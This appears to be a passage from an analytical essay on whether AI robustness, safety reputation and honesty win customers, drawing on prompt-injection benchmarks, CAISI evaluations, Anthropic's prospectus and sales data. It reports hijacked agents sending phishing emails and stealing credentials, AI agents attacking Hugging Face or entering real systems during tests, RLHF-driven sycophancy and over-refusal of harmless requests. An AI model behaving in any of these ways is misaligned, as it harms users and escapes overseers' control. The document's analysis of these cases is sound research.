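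The success of a prompt injection attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model reliably resists some attacks and is reliably weak against others.

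To see what a lower rate is worth to a customer, suppose attackers make a set of 15 good attempts on a company's email agent twice a year, and a successful hijack costs $100,000. With a 20% success rate the expected loss is

2 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $40,000 a year

and with a 2% rate it is $4,000. A careful buyer would pay up to $36,000 a year more for the more robust model. If a serious attacker comes along only once in 20 years, the difference is worth $900 a year. The benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed, but the buyer also needs to know how often they happen. A company can also avoid much of the loss by making an employee approve anything the agent sends, which reduces what it would pay for a robust model but uses up some of the time the agent saves.

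Buyers also have trouble comparing sellers. VentureBeat set out what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 had results for four kinds of use and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks in one kind of use. Google had published no results for Gemini 3, and Meta used an academic set of 97 tasks. OpenAI later added results to its GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which matters more to a company using agents. Buyers will struggle to reward robustness that they can't compare, which is an argument for public testing even if the defences need no subsidy.

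### DeepSeek and the appeal of a free model

People's use of models known to be insecure is better evidence of whether security sells than their statements about it. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

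CAISI is responsible for assessing "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary used its results to promote American models. But a separate test supports its finding about jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro still failed in 98–100% of attempts by low-skilled attackers.

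DeepSeek's weak security didn't stop people from downloading its models. NIST reported that downloads on model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. This increase came before CAISI published its findings, so it doesn't show that buyers ignored the warning. Downloads are also a poor measure of business demand, because the models are free, many of the people who download them are students or researchers, and a company that uses one to solve equations has little to fear from a malicious email. The figures don't show what a bank would pay for an agent that reads its customers' messages.

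CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. It was cheaper than the closest US match, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Comparing two models of similar ability could help economists estimate the price of security, but this evaluation reported only ability and cost. Even with security results, the lower cost could have other causes, such as DeepSeek's strategy of giving models away or customers' worries about a Chinese supplier.

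In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) looked at a free model from another Chinese company. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks tested worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer against automated attacks than other downloadable models, though not as long as the closed US models. It resisted jailbreaks better than earlier Chinese models, but CAISI pointed out that anyone who runs their own copy of a downloadable model can remove its safeguards. A seller of downloadable models therefore has little to gain from advertising jailbreak resistance, but could still advertise resistance to prompt injection, which the customer wants to keep.

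Z.ai didn't advertise GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. CAISI noted that the company had published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards, although it did promote the model's coding. If Z.ai had thought robustness won customers, it probably would have mentioned it. Its revenue has nonetheless doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Most of that growth came before GLM-5.2, so the model's better security can't explain it.

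### What would show that robustness wins contracts

Anthropic has long argued that security sells. In June 2024, CIO Dive reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped to win business and government customers by making models safe, secure and less prone to hallucination. He said about 8% of the company worked directly on security. He also said that customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service don't have to rely on Anthropic's security, and that in their place he too would have doubts about a young company. Some of the trust that wins Anthropic contracts may therefore be trust in Amazon.

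*Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated Anthropic sales brochure from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cites three customers in support of the claim. An executive at nCino, which makes software for banks, said that one of its first questions to suppliers was about their trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed "ahead of the competition". He also praised the model's performance. GitLab, a software company, mentioned both Claude's avoidance of unsafe behaviour and its accurate code. According to the brochure, the food-delivery company DoorDash halved the development time for a customer-service system, partly because Claude could resist prompt injection. These are real customers, but Anthropic chose them, and each gave several reasons for liking Claude.

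Better evidence would come from contracts. A seller might promise to compensate a customer whose agent is hijacked, or a buyer might insist on the right to leave if a model's attack success rate rises above some limit. An insurer that charged less to cover a more robust agent would put a price on the added robustness. Sellers also keep win-loss records, which note why they won or lost each deal. If Anthropic's records showed that it regularly beat cheaper or more capable rivals because of its prompt-injection results, that would be strong evidence. A pricing experiment like the one suggested for accuracy, but with an extra layer of protection instead of a lower error rate, would be better still.

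The evidence that resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection sells is weak. In McKinsey's survey on AI trust, most respondents saw security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents on a large scale. This suggests that security concerns can delay a purchase, but adoption has grown anyway, and the survey doesn't separate prompt injection from data leaks or ordinary hacking. NIST has announced that CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, evaluate AI systems during procurement. If officials then reject models that are easy to hijack, outsiders will be able to check that robustness helped win contracts.

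## Does a reputation for safety win business customers?

Some buyers may choose a model because they trust its maker. Anthropic has emphasized caution in its public image more than the other large AI developers have, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times its revenue a year earlier. Its reputation for caution may have helped, but the same models might have sold just as well without it.

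### Who makes the claim

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a profile for Fortune, reported that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others left OpenAI partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety. By Amodei's account, they had no idea how Anthropic would make money, but then found "synergies" between their safety work and what companies wanted, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarised a stronger version of his argument, in which companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, the same research earns money and lowers severe risk, as the case for public funding requires.

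Amodei also argued that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives. Companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive, he said, citing chatbots designed as "AI girlfriends". This may be a good reason to pursue business customers, but it doesn't explain why a business would pick Anthropic over another developer.

Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because it does what they ask, which she thinks shouldn't set a product apart but currently does. A customer can find out whether Claude does what they ask by trying it for a week, without knowing anything about Anthropic's views on catastrophic risk.

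The Amodeis have a large financial interest in the claim. The day after the profile appeared, Semafor reported that Anthropic had hired a law firm to start preparing for a possible stock-market listing. At the price investors eventually paid, the seven founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

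Investment sites repeat the claim less carefully. According to inter.capital, Anthropic's legal structure and steady output of safety research have made it "the default choice" in finance, law, defence and health care, where buyers examine a supplier's governance before signing. The company's dispute with the Pentagon casts doubt on the inclusion of defence. The same page lists Claude's long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and extended reasoning as the features customers cite most when they switch to it from another model.

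The best evidence for the claim in Kahn's profile comes from Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce. He said Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. These customers have a lot to lose from a leak, and they were asking for a particular supplier. But Johnston's job gives him a reason to speak well of the partnership. Kahn also reports that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' view, so they may have been responding to measurable security rather than to Anthropic's reputation.

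Suppose a bank finds two models equal on every test it can run but pays 5% more for the one whose maker it trusts. On a $2 million contract, the maker's reputation has earned it $100,000. If the bank instead chose that model because it scored better on the tests, the extra $100,000 is a return on the model's performance, and a less trusted company with the same scores could have won the contract.

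### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The figures deserve more trust than those in a sales brochure, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic ties its legal status as a public benefit corporation to its commitment to safety. Such a corporation has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

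The Indian Express (2026) reports that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It also reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September, up from just over 950 in the previous twelve, and that more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, after counting those who cut back or left. Since total revenue grew about fourteenfold, roughly $900 of every $1,400 came from customers Anthropic already had and $500 from new ones. This split is approximate because the two growth figures cover slightly different periods.

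Reputation should matter most to a buyer who hasn't yet used the product. By this rough calculation, nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who had already used Claude for a year and had decided to spend much more on it. By then they knew how well Claude worked, though trust could still have played a part, since a company that trusts a supplier may let its model into more systems.

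In its prospectus, Anthropic says it often wins business customers through individual users, who try Claude on their own, like it, and press their employers to adopt it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage calling these users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". On this account, Anthropic first has to win over an employee with a task to finish, who may care much less about the company's governance than a purchasing department would.

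The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also acknowledged it has to release increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue. Anthropic made no similar statement about safety in the most widely reported parts of the filing, although it did stress its values. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders' letter, which calls the company "deeply values-driven", and reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Long lists of risks protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how it expects to win business.

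Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the filing in detail and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Playing down safety is a little surprising if caution is one of the company's main commercial assets, though a company may describe itself differently to investors than to customers.

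A reputation for safety explains Anthropic's biggest customers least well. Two customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic didn't name them, but Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a repost of market commentary, guesses that they were Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. VentureBeat reported that these two coding tools supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate in 2025. A company that sells a coding tool needs a model that writes good code, and its users will complain quickly if it picks a worse one.

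The Indian Express reports that customers outside Anthropic's top five brought in 79% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 64% in the first. This shift could make a reputation for safety matter more, since banks and hospitals presumably make up a larger share of these customers than of the top five.

### Surveys and spending data

Surveys and payment records differed widely on market share in late 2025. A survey published by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first among business customers with roughly one-third of the market, followed by OpenAI with a quarter and Google with around a fifth. According to Kahn, OpenAI disputed the figures and said it had more than a million business customers.

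Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, tracks its customers' spending. In October 2025, 40.6% of those customers paid OpenAI and 16.6% paid Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

Both sets of figures could be right. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a firm as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month. A firm with one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends $1 million. In the summer of 2025, the two developers gave investors figures that put Anthropic slightly ahead in API sales, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion. So Anthropic probably led among companies that build products on models, while OpenAI had far more customers.

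By October 2026, Anthropic led on Ramp's measure too, with 44.8% of businesses paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist, and Freedom Bunker points out that Ramp shares several investors with Anthropic. However, he has published plenty of data unfavorable to Anthropic.

The number of firms that pay Anthropic is a poor guide to its income. One percent of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. If a reputation for caution won over thousands of small, careful firms, Anthropic's revenue would barely change. But a large hospital or bank probably doesn't buy its AI with a Ramp corporate card, so the data may miss the customers who care most about reputation.

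These market shares don't show why a company chose one supplier over another. The McKinsey and AlphaSense surveys recorded what businesses worried about and wanted, but not why they picked a supplier, and hardly any manager would tell a researcher that security is unimportant. It would be more useful to ask companies that had recently changed supplier why they switched, and to let them answer before showing them a list of reasons. Someone with no investment in any of the suppliers would have to run the survey.

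### Other reasons to buy Claude

Claude's skill at programming explains much of Anthropic's success. Kahn writes that Claude has been winning business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", above all coding, although the headline of Kahn's profile credits safety. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps. Its head of AI products called Anthropic's code generation "consistently impressive". Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for work with spreadsheets and presentations because it found Claude better at them.

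Microsoft's choice is especially informative, because Microsoft had a financial reason to stay with OpenAI and changed supplier for better performance.

Ramp's data also point to coding. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026, and customer-service teams for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects customer-service teams to favour cheaper and faster models, even though a trusted supplier should be worth more for a public chatbot than for a programming tool.

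Alignment research is still part of the explanation. A coding model that follows instructions has had some of the training described earlier, and Jensen's question about whether the model does what you ask is about alignment in the simplest sense. But the return would come from having a better model, and a developer with no reputation for caution could earn it in the same way.

According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic leads the AI race largely because it focused early on enterprise customers. OpenAI, by contrast, had 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and was building products for them such as a video generator and a shopping feature. Amodei would reply that Anthropic chose to focus on businesses partly for safety, but a company could choose the same market for purely financial reasons.

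Amazon also helped by committing to invest $8 billion in Anthropic and making Claude easy to use within its cloud service, the largest in the world, where many companies already keep their data. Kahn reports that this boosted Anthropic's relationship with Figma and many other customers. Anthropic has since reached agreements with Google's and Microsoft's cloud services too.

Of the factors commonly used to explain Anthropic's growth, only price worked against it. Anthropic was gaining customers when Kahn was writing even though rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude. Kahn thought most companies would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks. Some of the premium might also be for trust, but nobody can tell how much without a rival that matches Claude's quality.

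Businesses will pay only so much, even for quality. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the strongest model on the market when it came out in the summer of 2026, and it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that a month later, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in its sample bought from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) quoted the head of one company who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If buyers are reluctant to pay double for the best model, they are unlikely to pay much extra for a reputation alone.

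Anthropic changed its sales message shortly before the listing. In September, OpenAI warned customers that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Anthropic promised that its new models would interrupt people less, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic's tone as commercially friendly and OpenAI's as more sober. Fewer false alarms needn't make a model less safe, but Anthropic evidently thought customers wanted to hear about convenience.

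### What happened to sales after the incidents of 2026

If a reputation for safety wins customers, losing some of it should drive customers away. The summer of 2026 was a rough test of this. In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

Anthropic also had incidents. A testing environment run by an outside company mistakenly allowed internet access, and four of Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during exercises lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The Indian Express reports that in one case an early model gained administrator access, collected login details and read a person's personal information. Anthropic blamed the faulty environment and said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately evaded oversight.

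Ramp's monthly figures cover the period before and after. The June and August numbers come from subtracting Ramp's reported changes from the following month's totals.

| Month (2026) | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 42.4% | about 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | about 43.6% | about 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

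Neither company lost ground over the whole period. OpenAI fell slightly in August, the first full month after the Hugging Face attack, then gained 1.1 percentage points in September. Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation, barely changed in August and September and gained a point in October. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggests that overall adoption was levelling off, with more than half of businesses already paying for AI.

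Spending is a more sensitive measure, because a worried customer may cut back without cancelling. Freedom Bunker reports that token spending among Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July, then grew only 1.5% across August and September. Spending on Anthropic fell 13% in September. These figures look like what one would expect if customers had lost trust.

The amount of AI they used, however, kept rising. Ramp attributes the flat spending mainly to falling prices. In October, the average price of a token fell by 21% while spending rose by 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens bought changed by a factor of

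1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29

or a rise of about 29% in a month. Customers who were frightened of AI agents would hardly have used so much more of them.

Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter. Revenue was about $16.96 billion, up 47% on the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Combined with the half-year total, this implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue grew by about $6.8 billion between the first two quarters and by $5.4 billion between the next two. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) discussed this slowdown alongside Ramp's finding that spending by the heaviest spenders had peaked in July.

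If Anthropic had added as many dollars in the third quarter as in the second, it would have earned about $1.4 billion more than it did. This is a crude estimate of that summer's shortfall from all causes, including the incidents, price cuts, stronger competitors and any seasonal dip.

Mowshowitz blames the competition. He writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's models of that period, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter because he thought Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. He doesn't mention the incidents as a cause.

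OpenAI's sales fit his explanation better than they fit a loss of trust. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI said its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and its enterprise run rate doubled. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing an unnamed Reuters source, reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, with growth speeding up after Astra's launch. These figures are unaudited, and OpenAI had reason to present strong ones because it was raising money at the time. Run rates also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's quarterly revenue, because they reflect the end of a period rather than the whole of it.

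SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew fastest, but from a much smaller base. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes the growth to the company's coding tool, its large supply of computing power and a popular consumer agent.

The test is weak because both leading developers had incidents within weeks of each other, which leaves no clean comparison between a company that lost its reputation and one that kept it. Customers may also have decided that a mishap in a testing environment was little evidence about the product they were using. Large companies also take months to change suppliers, and some had committed to minimum spending, although Ramp reports that such contracts rarely bind customers tightly.

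It is also possible that customers now judge all AI developers together. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted by Boston 25 News, that a serious incident at any developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". If so, a careful company doesn't get the full benefit of its caution and suffers from its rivals' carelessness. But the overall share of Ramp's businesses paying for AI rose every month from July to October, so there was little sign of businesses giving up on AI in general either.

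The evidence can rule out a large, immediate loss of business, but not a smaller one, such as a few banks quietly postponing contracts, or a much larger one after an accident that harmed customers.

### The stock-market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, above the $70–78 it had first proposed, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the sale price. US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The Paypers puts the company's value at the close at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including all the shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

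Investors who had read about the incidents still bought shares, but their demand is poor evidence about why customers buy. Some may simply have wanted a stake in a leading AI company, and index funds have to buy large listed companies whatever their managers think of them. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers' valuations of Anthropic had fallen from up to $2 trillion in early October to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in early November. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents were several months old by then.

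## When do users prefer the less safe behaviour?

Alignment research is easiest to sell when users like the behaviour that safety researchers want, such as following an instruction. But users also like being told they are right, so sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) can make a product more popular and less safe. RLHF can encourage sycophancy because it trains a model to produce responses that people approve of.

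### How approval teaches flattery

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure his cold, which is false because viruses cause colds. One possible reply agrees with him and another corrects him. Labellers compare the two, and 55% prefer the one that agrees. The reward model fits its scores to these choices, so it scores the agreeing reply higher by

log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

This gap is small, but reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards higher scores. In theory, it multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model agrees half the time and β is 0.2, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the model agrees 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, it agrees 88% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would agree almost every time, though real training stops well short of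 this limit.

The effect of β also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. If it had agreed only 1% of the time because it knew the facts well, a β of 0.2 would raise that to just 2.7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They also tested it on factual questions, adding a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they then sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Optimisation therefore reduced sycophancy on most questions, but a model trained with full RLHF was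 still more sycophantic overall than one trained only to imitate good answers.

Labellers might favour replies that agree with the user because agreement feels kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second problem is worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, though they didn't test this.

One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the effect exactly. But the developer needs a detector that can recognise such agreement, even when the user only implies the belief. Training against an unreliable detector may just teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

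### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

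OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The people who press those buttons also wrote the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues later warned about.

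The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

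Once everybody had the update, OpenAI saw that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when A/B tests look good.

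Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company at fault, and a technical oversight is a more comfortable explanation than a commercial choice. But OpenAI had little reason to invent its admission that ordinary product testing favoured the worse model.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after the episode. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. They weren't asking for the withdrawn update, and some may simply have preferred GPT-4o's writing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the user discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy it analysed, including worries that constant validation would reinforce bad decisions. Other users valued the behaviour, and many treated ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy.

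Later reports described much worse outcomes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on OpenAI and sycophancy responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling". In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster emotional dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the April test had been more likely to come back to the flattering version, and that the head of ChatGPT had since set staff a target for daily users. If the report is right, the company was measuring success partly by a number that flattery increases. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended to make the model flatter people.

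*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which users talked for longer when chatbots endorsed their delusions. This is only a correlation, and people experiencing delusions may write more regardless of how the chatbot replies.

### What controlled studies found

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the traits of the people who seek it out. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The team first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

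In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned either a sycophantic chatbot, which supported them, or one that criticised them. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Many described it as objective or fair.

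However, the comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025, preprint) told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have been avoiding a scolding more than seeking praise. The team acknowledged that it had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as support.

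In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels and chose which one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. They chose it mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to.

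In another of the studies, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect was small, and the measure had been registered as exploratory.

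In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked to a neutral one. Cheng's team measured different things, but this result suggests that part of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot making people humbler. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT made people's decisions less polarised.

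Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked whether more flattery earns more approval. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, the default had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The four were almost equal on general knowledge but diverged when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

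| Version of the model | General knowledge questions right | Right after pressure from the user | Told both sides of a dispute that they weren't at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5 against 4.41 for the default, and trusted it less than the default. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default.

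A seller therefore gains nothing by making an ordinary model flatter people more, but may lose approval by making it more honest. The default model already agreed with users a lot, so the easiest commercial choice is to leave it alone. Developers might lose less approval if they could make correction sound kinder, since Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. Warmth has its own risks, though, as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports.

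### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the opposite problem, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, for example when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer. Refusing makes the product worse for the programmer without making anyone safer.

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many they decline. The rates depend heavily on the requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of especially confusing prompts, and 23.6% went unanswered. A separate security classifier blocked 17.4%, and the model itself declined another 6.2%, so about three-quarters of the unanswered prompts were due to the classifier rather than to how Anthropic had trained the model.

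Models rarely refuse ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to each of four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. GPT-4o's rate reached 2% in Zulu, so the average can hide worse service for some users.

Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is a common but unreliable way to count refusals. On a large pool of harmless and harmful prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judging the whole reply gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and judging the whole reply gave 11.5%, because Opus 5 declined in a more conversational way. The phrase search therefore made GPT-5 mini look more than four times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, while judging the whole reply put the ratio under two.

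A low refusal rate can also mean that a model answers requests it should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of prompts about biological research, therefore began by giving 19 models 15 requests that any well-aligned model should decline. Eight models declined at least 95% of them, but seven declined only 9% to 73%. A buyer who saw only the refusal rates on legitimate research questions might have mistaken some of those seven for the models with the best judgment.

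Some over-refusal makes a model safer. If two people ask which household cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed, one may want to avoid the gas and the other to make it. The model gets the same question from both, so it has to answer both or refuse both. But much over-refusal adds no safety, as Anthropic showed when its newer classifiers refused fewer harmless requests than the older design without letting more attacks through.

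The market is better at correcting over-refusal than sycophancy, because a user who gets a refusal knows it immediately and can try a competitor. Flattery is harder to notice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave novices a machine-learning problem and chatbots with high and low sycophancy. The participants felt they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, but didn't rate it any more helpful or reliable. One who did badly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed his own questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it had correctly told him his theory was wrong.

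### Is sycophancy a failure of alignment?

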